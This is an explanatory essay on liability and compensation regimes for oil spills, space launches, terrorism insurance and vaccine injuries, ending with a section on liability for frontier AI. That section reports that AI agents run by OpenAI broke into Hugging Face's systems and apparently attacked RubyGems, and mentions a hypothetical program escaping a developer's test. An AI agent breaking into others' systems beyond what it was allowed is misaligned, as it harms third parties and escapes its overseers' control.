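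On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required BP to pay for the whole clean-up but capped its liability for other damages at $75 million.

BP waived the cap and, in June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It also suspended its dividend. In 2015 it settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, including $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources and a civil penalty of $5.5 billion. By early 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion, which also included the clean-up, payments to businesses and residents, and criminal penalties. That is about 65 times what the IOPC Funds have paid for all incidents since 1978.

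BP's waiver of the cap was a limited concession, because it would probably have lost the cap anyway when a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. The cap also did not apply to the clean-up, the penalties or claims under state law. BP had a further reason to waive it, since it wanted to go on drilling in American waters and needed federal leases and permits to do so. But a company without BP's resources could not have paid $65 billion, whatever its liability or incentives. BP had earned almost $17 billion in 2009, could sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets, and negotiated up to 18 years to pay parts of the 2015 settlement.

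Suppose a company worth $1 billion had owned the well alone, and the accident had caused $50 billion in clean-up costs and damage. The law required offshore operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million for a spill, depending on its possible size.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operator's assets | $1 billion |
| Insurance, at the highest required amount | $0.15 billion |
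| Federal trust fund, at its 2010 limit per accident | $1 billion |
| Congress, or else the victims | $47.85 billion |

Breaking the liability cap would have made almost no difference to these victims. American law does not channel all claims to the operator, so they might have collected something from the rig's owner and the contractors. A small company would also often have richer partners. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of BP's well, paid BP $4 billion towards the cost. Even so, Congress would have had to decide whether to help the victims with public money, much as it does after a hurricane. The Gulf Coast's compensation therefore depended largely on which company happened to be drilling there.

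The rules have changed little since BP's spill. Proposals in Congress to raise the liability cap to $10 billion or abolish it failed. The federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised the cap to $133.65 million to reflect inflation since 1990 (BOEM 2014) and later to $167.8 million, about a quarter of 1% of what BP paid. Lifting the cap without requiring more insurance would put more of a rich company's money at risk but do little to ensure that a poor company could pay. Requiring billions of dollars of insurance would probably drive small companies out of deepwater drilling, and they have opposed it for that reason.

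### Did liability reduce spills?

Tankers spill far less oil than they used to. ITOPF, an organisation that advises shipowners on spills, counted about 25 spills a year of more than 700 tonnes in the 1970s and about two a year in the 2010s. It is hard to tell how much liability contributed, because governments tightened several kinds of rules at around the same time. The Oil Pollution Act both raised liability and required new tankers to have double hulls, with an empty space between the cargo and the sea. Europe sped up its ban on single-hulled tankers after the *Prestige* spill, shortly before the treaty limits on liability rose. Better navigation and port inspections also helped.

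Double hulls clearly account for some of the improvement. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage*, compared accidents in American waters and found that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. The study measures only how much oil escapes once an accident has happened. Liability is also supposed to prevent accidents, by making owners spend more on crews and maintenance, so the study does not test liability's main effect.

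The timing suggests that liability helped reduce spills. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a US National Research Council report, noted that spills in American waters had dropped sharply from 1991, when most tankers still had single hulls. It listed owners' greater awareness of the financial consequences among the likely reasons, along with other safety measures. But the *Exxon Valdez* spill had also frightened the industry and its regulators, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of that shock from the effect of the law that followed.

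Higher liability can also change who carries the oil. In 1990 Shell announced that its own tankers would stop calling at most American ports because of the risk of unlimited liability. If a less wealthy shipowner takes over such a route, victims of a spill can collect less from the new carrier, which also has less to lose by causing one.

The clearest evidence that financial responsibility improves safety in the oil industry comes from wells on land. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required drillers to provide financial security in advance, which made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Potential losses from these wells were far smaller than those from a deep-water blowout, so insurers and other guarantors could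 afford to provide the security.

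## Space launches and cross-border damage: when the state itself is liable

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, makes states liable for damage from space objects, even if a private company built and launched them. If a company's rocket falls on a foreign town, a government pays for the damage and can then try to recover the money from the company. When a tanker spills oil on a foreign coast, by contrast, the tanker's owner and the companies that receive oil pay.

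### What the launching state owes

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to prove only that the space object caused the damage and how much was lost. The launching state owes less if it can show that the claimant country or its people contributed to the damage, either deliberately or through gross negligence. A natural disaster does not excuse the launching state, and its liability has no cap, whereas the nuclear and oil treaties limit what victims can collect.

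A launching state pays for damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit only if it was at fault. This is reasonable because both sides chose to put something there. However, the Convention does not define fault, and satellites have few agreed traffic rules. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one in a collision, and neither country made a formal claim. If a collision in orbit drops debris on a third country, that country can demand full payment from either launching state.

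The Convention does not mention private companies, but it covers their launches because its definition of a launching state includes any state "from whose territory or facility a space object is launched". The United States is therefore liable if a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida causes damage abroad. One satellite can have several launching states, because the definition also includes a state that launches an object itself or pays another to launch it.

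It is less clear which state is liable for a launch from international waters, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that Sea Launch, a multinational group that launched rockets from a converted oil platform, needed an American licence because one of its owners was American.

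Victims cannot bring claims under the Convention themselves. Their government has to claim for them through diplomatic channels, and may decide not to. The Convention also excludes the launching state's own nationals, so an American whose house is hit by an American rocket has to rely on American law. If negotiations fail for a year, either government can demand a three-member claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. The Soviet Union had refused compulsory binding arbitration.

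### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet government had not warned Canada. Its ambassador said that day that the reactor's design ensured it would be completely destroyed during re-entry, but searchers later found debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the pieces were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill.

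Canada claimed just over 6 million Canadian dollars. Its statement of claim, which appears in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), on the Japanese space agency's website, gives the costs:

| | Cost to Canada (C$ million) | Claimed (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Search and clean-up, January to April 1978 | 12.05 | 4.41 |
| Search and clean-up, April to October 1978 | 1.92 | 1.63 |
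| **Total** | **13.97** | **6.04** |

Canada's claim was modest. According to Schwartz and Berlin (1982) in *After the Fall*, it left out what Canada would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, as well as interest and the roughly $3 million that the United States had spent helping.

Canada had a good but not certain legal case. The Convention covers injury and damage to property, but the debris had hurt nobody and fallen mostly on empty land. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm by searching. It also argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by coming down there. Schwartz and Berlin thought this last argument extremely weak.

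No tribunal ruled on any of this. After three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and 21% of what the accident had cost Canada. The payment settled "all matters connected with the disintegration", so Canada gave up the right it had reserved to claim for damage discovered later. The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability.

The Convention led to the Soviet Union paying for an accident within about three years, whereas no one got it to pay after Chernobyl. But Canada was rich enough to spend C$14 million first and negotiate afterwards. The sum was also trivial for the Soviet Union, so the case is weak evidence of what a government would do if it owed billions.

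### The American launch regime

A government that is liable for private launches has a good reason to license them and to seek reimbursement for what it pays. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, and the cost of an accident is divided into three layers. The launch company insures the first layer. The government may pay the second, if Congress appropriates the money. The company is responsible for anything above that.

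The size of the first layer depends on the *maximum probable loss*. The FAA simulates many ways in which a launch could fail and estimates how many members of the public each would kill or seriously injure. It ignores outcomes with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. It then multiplies the largest remaining number of casualties by $3 million and adds 25% for property damage. If that number is 20, the company needs $75 million of insurance:

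20 × $3 million × 1.25 = $75 million

Under eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006), which is still in force, the FAA cannot require more than $500 million of insurance, or more than insurers offer at a reasonable price. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) puts the average requirement at $51 million for licences issued in 2016. Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval On Condition Of $500 Million* reports that SpaceX needed the full $500 million for the ninth flight of Starship, its largest rocket. The policy must also protect the launch company's customers and suppliers and the government. Each party involved in the launch agrees not to sue the others over its own losses.

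Congress set the government's layer at $1.5 billion in 1988 and linked it to inflation. GAO estimated it at $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation since then would bring it to roughly $4 billion. Suppose a rocket with a maximum probable loss of $100 million causes $6 billion of damage:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Launch company's insurance | $0.1 billion |
| US government, if Congress appropriates the money | About $4 billion |
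| Launch company | About $1.9 billion |

A company with less than $1.9 billion can't pay for the whole top layer. Who bears the shortfall depends on the victims' nationality. If they are foreigners, the United States owes their governments the full $6 billion under the Convention, whether or not Congress has voted the money, and it can ask the company to reimburse the top layer. If they are Americans, the Convention doesn't cover them, and they bear whatever the company can't pay unless Congress decides to help.

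The insurance for an orbital launch can also lapse 30 days after the rocket's engines ignite or its payload separates, whichever is later. For claims that arise after the required period, the government's layer starts "from the first dollar of loss". Cosmos 954 came down four months after its launch, so such insurance would have paid nothing.

The government's layer applies only if the company completes its licence application by 30 September 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §50915*, a copy of the statute. Congress added three years to the deadline in December 2024, SpaceNews reported, and had already extended it many times. The layer has never cost taxpayers anything. GAO found in 2012 that no commercial launch anywhere had produced a claim large enough to reach a government's share.

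### Is the insurance requirement too low?

GAO has criticised the FAA's calculation for more than a decade. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) concluded that the figure of $3 million per casualty, unchanged since the 1980s, was probably too low. Adjusted for inflation, it would be about $8 million today, and the company in the example would need $200 million of insurance instead of $75 million. The government's layer rises with inflation, so the state has gradually taken on a larger share of the risk without anyone deciding that it should.

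In 2018 GAO added that the FAA had adopted a better model without reconsidering the 1 in 10 million threshold, which determines where the company's share ends and the government's begins. According to GAO, the FAA had carried out one of that report's four recommendations by May 2026.

Industry wants a lower insurance requirement. FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by a committee drawn mainly from aerospace and aviation, recommends keeping the $3 million figure and relaxing the threshold to 1 in a million. According to the report, the FAA never derived its threshold from insurance data. In 1996 the agency thought a launch from a federal site had at most about a 1 in a million chance of hurting a member of the public. A threshold of 1 in a million would have made the maximum probable loss zero, and companies would have needed no insurance. The FAA therefore chose a stricter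 threshold.

The committee is right that the threshold is arbitrary, but that does not make it too strict. The committee also cites about 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to the uninvolved public. As with reactors, that record is far too short to be used to distinguish between such small risks.

The committee considers $300–400 million of cover unreasonable and probably unobtainable across the whole industry, but insurers told GAO in 2012 that they would generally sell up to $500 million per launch. Companies were then paying about 1% of the amount covered. At that price, raising cover from $100 million to $500 million would add $4 million to the cost of a launch, which would be a serious expense for a company with a small rocket but not for the largest companies. Launch companies therefore get some free protection that insurers were willing to sell, unlike reactor owners,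 whose free protection is against losses that no insurer would take on.

GAO also reported that China, France and Russia put no limit on the government's share. American companies can therefore argue that they need federal help to compete, although GAO could not establish whether customers would go elsewhere without it.

### Britain's limits on what operators repay

Britain started with the opposite approach. Its Outer Space Act of 1986 required operators to reimburse the government for every claim, without limit. No insurer sells unlimited cover, and satellite companies complained that the rule put them at a disadvantage. Parliament allowed a cap in 2015, and the government set it at €60 million for most satellite missions.

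Under the Space Industry Act of 2018, an operator launching from Britain is strictly liable to people it injures in Britain and must reimburse the government for foreign claims. The regulator could limit that reimbursement in the operator's licence but did not have to. The Space Industry (Indemnities) Act of 2025 made a limit compulsory in every licence, which turned an existing policy into a legal guarantee for investors.

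British taxpayers therefore bear all foreign claims above the limit, however large. In the American system, liability for the top layer of claims returns to the company, so a rich launch company has more to lose than it would in Britain. This makes little practical difference to a start-up, which would run out of money long before claims reached the top layer.

### When the accident has nothing to do with space

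No general treaty makes a state pay for the damage other accidents cause across its borders. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that develops international law, summarised the ordinary rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state must make reparation if it breaks an international obligation, but it is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled the company or adopted the conduct as its own.

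A state can still break its own duty to supervise. The usual standard is *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other countries. This works much like negligence. If a chemical plant poisons a river that flows into a neighbouring country, the plant's government owes nothing as long as it had sensible rules and enforced them.

In the best-known case, *Trail Smelter*, a tribunal in the 1930s found Canada liable for damage that fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, had done to farmland in the United States. But Canada had agreed by treaty to arbitrate the dispute and carry out the decision, and few governments have accepted similar terms since. The tribunal also required serious harm and clear evidence.

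The UN's International Law Commission began to study liability without wrongdoing in 1978, the year Cosmos 954 crashed, and finished in 2006 with principles for allocating the loss from hazardous activities. Under these principles, the operator should pay first. Each state should make operators strictly liable, require them to hold insurance or other financial security, and set up industry funds where appropriate. If the money is not enough to compensate foreign victims promptly and adequately, the state should make sure more is available.

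Under these principles, the state's job is to make sure that somebody pays, possibly with public money, but the state itself is not liable. This is a sensible design, close to that of the oil and nuclear treaties. But the principles are not binding, and they are consistently worded as what states "should" do. Governments have been reluctant to go further. The Council of Europe's 1993 Lugano Convention, which would have made operators of dangerous activities strictly liable for environmental damage, never came into force.

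### The sponsor of a seabed mine

A seabed mining case exposed the gap that due diligence leaves. A private company that wants to mine the ocean floor beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, sponsored one such company in 2008. Nauru then worried that an accident could cost more than it could afford, and its request for clarity led to an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

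In February 2011 the Chamber held that a sponsoring state is liable only if it fails in its own duties and that failure is linked to the damage. The state must pass suitable laws and enforce them. If it does, it owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay. The Chamber rejected *residual liability*, under which the sponsor would cover whatever the company could not, because the law of the sea treaty does not provide for it.

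Suppose a mining company with $100 million causes $2 billion of damage. If the sponsoring state supervised it properly, no one else is legally required to pay the remaining $1.9 billion. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested a trust fund to cover it. Drafts of the international mining rules have since included a compensation fund, but a fund helps only if it holds enough money before the accident.

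The Chamber did close off one way of avoiding responsibility by holding that rich and poor sponsors generally owe the same care. Otherwise, companies would register in countries with weak rules, as some shipowners do. But states, like companies, can be unable to pay damages. Residual liability would not have helped victims much if the sponsor was Nauru, whose whole economy is far smaller than $1.9 billion.

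### Why space is different

States probably accepted strict liability in space because it looked cheap and there was no practical alternative. In the 1960s governments carried out almost all launches, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of them. A state that accepted liability would therefore pay mainly for damage caused by its own rockets, not by thousands of private factories. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, while the United States wanted to let them in. In the Outer Space Treaty they agreed that companies could operate there if states supervised them and took responsibility for them.

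A fault rule would also have been nearly useless to victims. Satellites pass over countries that never agreed to the risk, and many belong to secret military programmes. Canada asked about the reactor on the day Cosmos 954 crashed, but the Soviet Union took months to give useful answers. Canada could hardly have proved that Soviet engineers were careless, but it had little trouble proving that the satellite was Soviet, since one fragment had Cyrillic lettering.

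Other cross-border harm is often much harder to trace to one country. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that deployed it is a fairly obvious defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled, and no equivalent of a launch site identifies the state that should pay.

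Governments also had little reason to expect large bills. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper's count of at least 45 cases before 1979 of space debris landing in another country. The only casualty was a Cuban cow. A government with reactors or chemical plants near its borders could face a far larger bill.

Schwartz and Berlin also argue from fairness. A court within one country may excuse some harm because the activity benefits the whole community, but separate countries do not form such a community, so one country should not have to bear damage for another's benefit. This is a good argument for strict liability between states, but it applies equally to reactors and chemical plants, so it cannot explain why governments accepted the rule only for space.

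## Terrorism insurance and vaccines: the state as insurer

The US government also covers losses that no treaty makes it responsible for. After insurers stopped covering terrorism in 2001, the government promised to share the cost of future attacks. It had already taken over most claims for vaccine injuries, because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Congress mainly wanted to keep terrorism insurance and vaccines on sale.

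### Why insurers stopped covering terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra. The attacks of 11 September cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began excluding terrorism from new policies.

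Insurers still had money after paying their claims, but they no longer knew what to charge for terrorism coverage, because terrorists choose their targets and past attacks are little help in predicting the next one. A single attack could also produce claims on many buildings and thousands of workers at once.

The withdrawal affected businesses that no terrorist had threatened, since banks usually want insurance on a building before they lend against it. Congress worried that construction would stall and rents would rise. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby, counted more than $15 billion of delayed or cancelled projects in 2002, although it was campaigning for federal help at the time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode in calling for a government backstop for the worst AI losses.

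### What insurers and the Treasury would pay

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, requires commercial property and liability insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. Insurers can set their own price, subject to state rules, and customers can decline the cover.

After an attack, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. To qualify, the attack must have been intended to coerce the public or influence the government, and the losses must reach $5 million. The Treasury pays only if certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a calendar year.

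Each insurer first pays a deductible, equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the types of insurance the Act covers. It then pays 20% of its remaining losses, and the Treasury pays 80%. An insurer with $5 billion in premiums and a $6 billion loss would share it as follows:

| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion (the deductible) | $1 billion | Nothing |
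| Remaining $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| **Total** | **$2 billion** | **$4 billion** |

The Treasury charges nothing in advance for this protection and recovers its money afterwards through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. If the $6 billion were the only terrorism loss that year, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of what it had paid, or $5.6 billion. That is about 1.7% of the $327 billion in premiums that insurers earned in the covered lines in 2025. The surcharge works like a retrospective premium, but insurers' customers pay it, including those who declined terrorism cover.

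The Treasury has to recover a smaller share of its payments after a very large attack. Each year it calculates a threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026, and it must recover 140% of the difference between that threshold and insurers' own share of the losses. Suppose an attack causes $100 billion of insured losses and the affected insurers' deductibles total $30 billion. Insurers would pay $44 billion and the Treasury $56 billion. The Treasury would have to collect $20.6 billion in surcharges and could choose whether to collect the other $35.4 billion or leave it to taxpayers.

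The programme applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses a year. Above that, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, so businesses bear the remaining losses even if they bought cover.

Congress has gradually moved risk back to insurers. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of premiums and the federal share 90%, so the insurer in the first example would have paid about $0.9 billion instead of $2 billion. Today the industry's deductibles total about $65 billion. If another attack cost as much as 11 September, and the losses fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, the Treasury would pay nothing. A real attack would hit some insurers much harder than others, and the Treasury would help pay those insurers' losses.

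### Has the terrorism backstop worked?

The programme has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). There is therefore evidence on whether businesses can buy cover, but not on how quickly or fairly the Treasury would pay.

Terrorism cover did return, and in 2026 the Treasury found that it was generally available and affordable and that most policies included some. Insurers have earned about $64 billion in premiums for it since 2003, between 1% and 2% of all their premiums in the covered lines. Slightly fewer customers have been buying it recently, and the Treasury couldn't tell why.

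It is harder to show that the backstop is the reason. The Treasury relied partly on comments from 18 organisations, most of which represented insurers, brokers or large buyers of insurance, who all benefit from the programme. State insurance regulators have less to gain, but their national association told the Treasury that they also support it (NAIC, 2026). Congress let the programme lapse for twelve days in January 2015 without much disruption, but insurers expected it to be renewed, so this doesn't show what they would do without it.

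In 2014, Tom LaTourrette and Noreen Clancy of RAND concluded that ending the programme would probably cost the government more than keeping it for attacks causing up to about $50 billion of losses. Without it, more businesses would be uninsured, and Congress would probably give them aid that it could not recover through surcharges. The conclusion depends on how much aid Congress would give, but its record after floods suggests that it would find it hard to refuse.

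Critics object that the government gives insurers free reinsurance. The Treasury covers a share of insurers' losses without charging them premiums, unlike the federal disaster reinsurer that Moss proposed, and this makes it hard for private reinsurers to compete. Congress also intended the programme to last three years but has renewed it four times.

Defenders of federal cover reply that only the government has the intelligence needed to judge the risk, and that its own policies affect how likely an attack is. Moral hazard is also less of a worry than with a reactor, because the insured businesses do not cause the attacks. They can still reduce the damage by improving security or choosing a different location, and free federal cover gives them slightly less reason to do so.

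The programme may not help with some of the worst attacks. An insurer that excludes nuclear, chemical or biological damage from its ordinary cover can usually exclude it from terrorism cover too. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because state law requires it to cover terrorism without a limit. Cyberattacks may also fall outside the programme, since criminals who want a ransom are not trying to coerce the public, and investigators may never identify the attackers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank, argues that Congress should create a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk.

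The programme expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 for a bill to extend it, the American Public Power Association reports, and senators offered their version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House bill would extend the programme to the end of 2034, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). It would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026).

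### The swine flu indemnity of 1976

The government insured vaccine makers long before it insured anyone against terrorism. In February 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers for injuries from such a large campaign, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without insurance.

In August Congress passed a law that made people sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government kept the right to recover its payments from any negligent manufacturer. About 45 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

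People filed about 4,000 claims, and the government eventually paid roughly $90 million. The insurers had been right that the risk was real, but this was only about $2 for each person vaccinated, so a small charge on each dose could have covered it.

### A tax on every dose

In the early 1980s parents sued manufacturers over injuries they blamed on childhood vaccines, especially the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Some companies stopped making vaccines and the others raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP).

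An injured person has to claim from VICP before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Officials keep a table of injuries and the time within which each should appear after vaccination. If an injury matches the table, the programme normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the claimant has to show that the vaccine probably caused it.

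Court officers called special masters decide the claims. The programme usually pays claimants' lawyers even if the claim fails, so people without much money can find a lawyer. Anyone who rejects the decision can still sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

A tax on vaccines pays for all this. The rate is 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. In fiscal 2025 the tax raised $131 million and the trust fund earned $169 million in interest. By September 2025 the fund held $4.66 billion, enough for almost 15 years of spending at the 2025 rate.

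VICP pays a much larger share of its money to victims than litigation often does. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that administers the programme, puts total payments at about $5.7 billion, of which claimants' lawyers received 11%. After Three Mile Island, handling and fighting claims took about 40% of what insurers paid. This comparison somewhat overstates VICP's advantage, because the 11% excludes the government's own costs.

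Claims still take two to three years on average, partly because the law allows only eight special masters. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit on awards for pain and suffering or death. If the limit had kept up with inflation since 1988, it would be about $700,000. The fund holds $4.66 billion, so the low limit is hard to justify on grounds of cost.

Others think the programme pays too readily. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. This is partly deliberate, since paying some doubtful claims avoids long trials.

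Neither the tax nor the shield gives manufacturers much reason to make vaccines safer. A company pays the same tax per dose however many people its vaccine injures, so the public depends mainly on regulators to keep unsafe vaccines off the market. The best argument for accepting this is that vaccination also protects people who have not been vaccinated, whereas a chemical plant gives its neighbours no comparable benefit. Manufacturers cannot charge unvaccinated people for this protection, so full liability might leave the country with too few vaccines.

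Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has called the programme corrupt and wants it to cover more conditions, including autism, although research has found no link between vaccines and autism. In October 2026 he launched a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Adding a common condition to the injury table could bankrupt the fund. About 9,300 awards of $500,000 each would empty it, and far more American children than that have autism.

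### Immunity in an emergency

Congress gave manufacturers stronger protection in 2005, when it was worried about bioterrorism and pandemic flu. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, the health secretary can issue a declaration covering vaccines, drugs and other products needed in an emergency. Companies that make or distribute those products are then immune from lawsuits unless they commit wilful misconduct.

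While a declaration is in force, injured people can claim only from the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). Congress funds CICP through annual appropriations, not a dedicated tax. Officials decide claims without a hearing, and claimants cannot appeal to a court or have their lawyers' fees paid. COVID-19 products have no injury table, so each claimant must provide strong medical evidence that the product caused a serious injury.

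CICP claimants must also file within a year of receiving the product, whereas VICP generally allows three years from the first symptom. Someone who falls ill after thirteen months has already missed the CICP deadline.

The programme was far too small for the pandemic. According to GAO, it received 491 claims in its first decade, then 13,333 claims related to COVID-19 by June 2024. By February 2023, more than two years after vaccination began, it had paid no COVID-19 claims.

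### What the two programmes have paid

The latest official figures, including those in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), show how differently claimants have fared:

| | VICP, 1988 to August 2026 | CICP, 2010 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (2%) |
| Paid | 13,283 | 90 |
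| Still pending | About 3,400 | 6,756 |
| Total paid to claimants | $5.0 billion | Just over $13 million by early 2026 |

Three large awards account for about three-quarters of the CICP money, and most of the others were below $10,000.

Publicity about COVID-19 vaccines probably attracted many weak claims, and VICP pays for some fairly minor injuries, such as a shoulder injured by the needle, so the gap does not prove that CICP has wrongly refused thousands of people. But 73% of CICP's refusals were for missing medical records or late filing, and only 21% were for insufficient proof or no covered injury. Most unsuccessful claimants therefore never got a decision on whether the product had harmed them.

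CICP has at least become faster. It had decided 3,483 claims by June 2024, according to GAO's *COVID-19*, and it decided another 4,521 in the next two years. But the number of people it found eligible rose by only 57 in those two years.

Under VICP, people give up most of their right to sue but gain access to a compensation fund, a lawyer paid by the program and an easier case to prove. The PREP Act takes away more of that right and gives people much less in return. An Illinois bill to shield AI developers from some claims also raises the issue of what victims get in return, because the shield would save developers money whether or not anyone compensated the victims.

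Money was not the main obstacle to better compensation for COVID-19 vaccine injuries. Americans received over 670 million doses by May 2023. A 75-cent tax on each would have raised about $500 million, nearly forty times what the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) has paid for all its claims. To spend that money well, the programme would also have needed more staff and a longer deadline for filing claims.

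Supporters of the PREP Act can point out that companies delivered COVID-19 vaccines within a year, before anyone could know much about rare side effects. Without immunity, manufacturers might have hesitated, as they did in 1976. But the government also ordered huge quantities in advance, so the immunity's contribution is hard to judge. The 1976 law protected manufacturers while letting injured people sue the government, so Congress could have protected the companies without leaving victims with such a weak remedy.

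Some members of Congress have proposed moving COVID-19 vaccines into VICP and giving that program more special masters and higher limits on awards. Another proposal would replace CICP with a system that is funded before a pandemic and starts automatically when one is declared. Neither proposal has advanced, and under current law CICP will continue to cover COVID-19 vaccines until the end of 2029.

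## Who is liable today for harm done by a frontier AI system

Congress has set special liability rules for reactor accidents, rocket launches and vaccine injuries, but not for AI. People harmed by a frontier AI system in the United States have to rely on ordinary negligence, product liability and computer-crime law, which courts have barely begun to apply to such systems. The European Union has a new directive that makes it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm but does not cover others.

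### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and attributed it mainly to a research model that it used only internally, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright.

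Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions to contain the breach, but its losses are not publicly known. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. Delangue asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for research on cyber defence. That sum was not an estimate of the company's losses, since much of the benefit would have gone to other researchers. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote, and no payment to Hugging Face is publicly known.

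On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, suing OpenAI in a California court. The agents had not attacked LASST, but it says the incident diverted its work and resources (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, so Hugging Face would receive no money even if LASST won. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

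Other victims may have claims too. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' behaviour. In May 2026 an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Some victims of AI systems may never be able to sue because they won't find out who harmed them.

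### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Negligence is probably Hugging Face's best claim. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so it could not blame a customer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had described a hypothetical case much like this one, in which a program escapes from a developer's test and damages computers elsewhere, and concluded that the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law.

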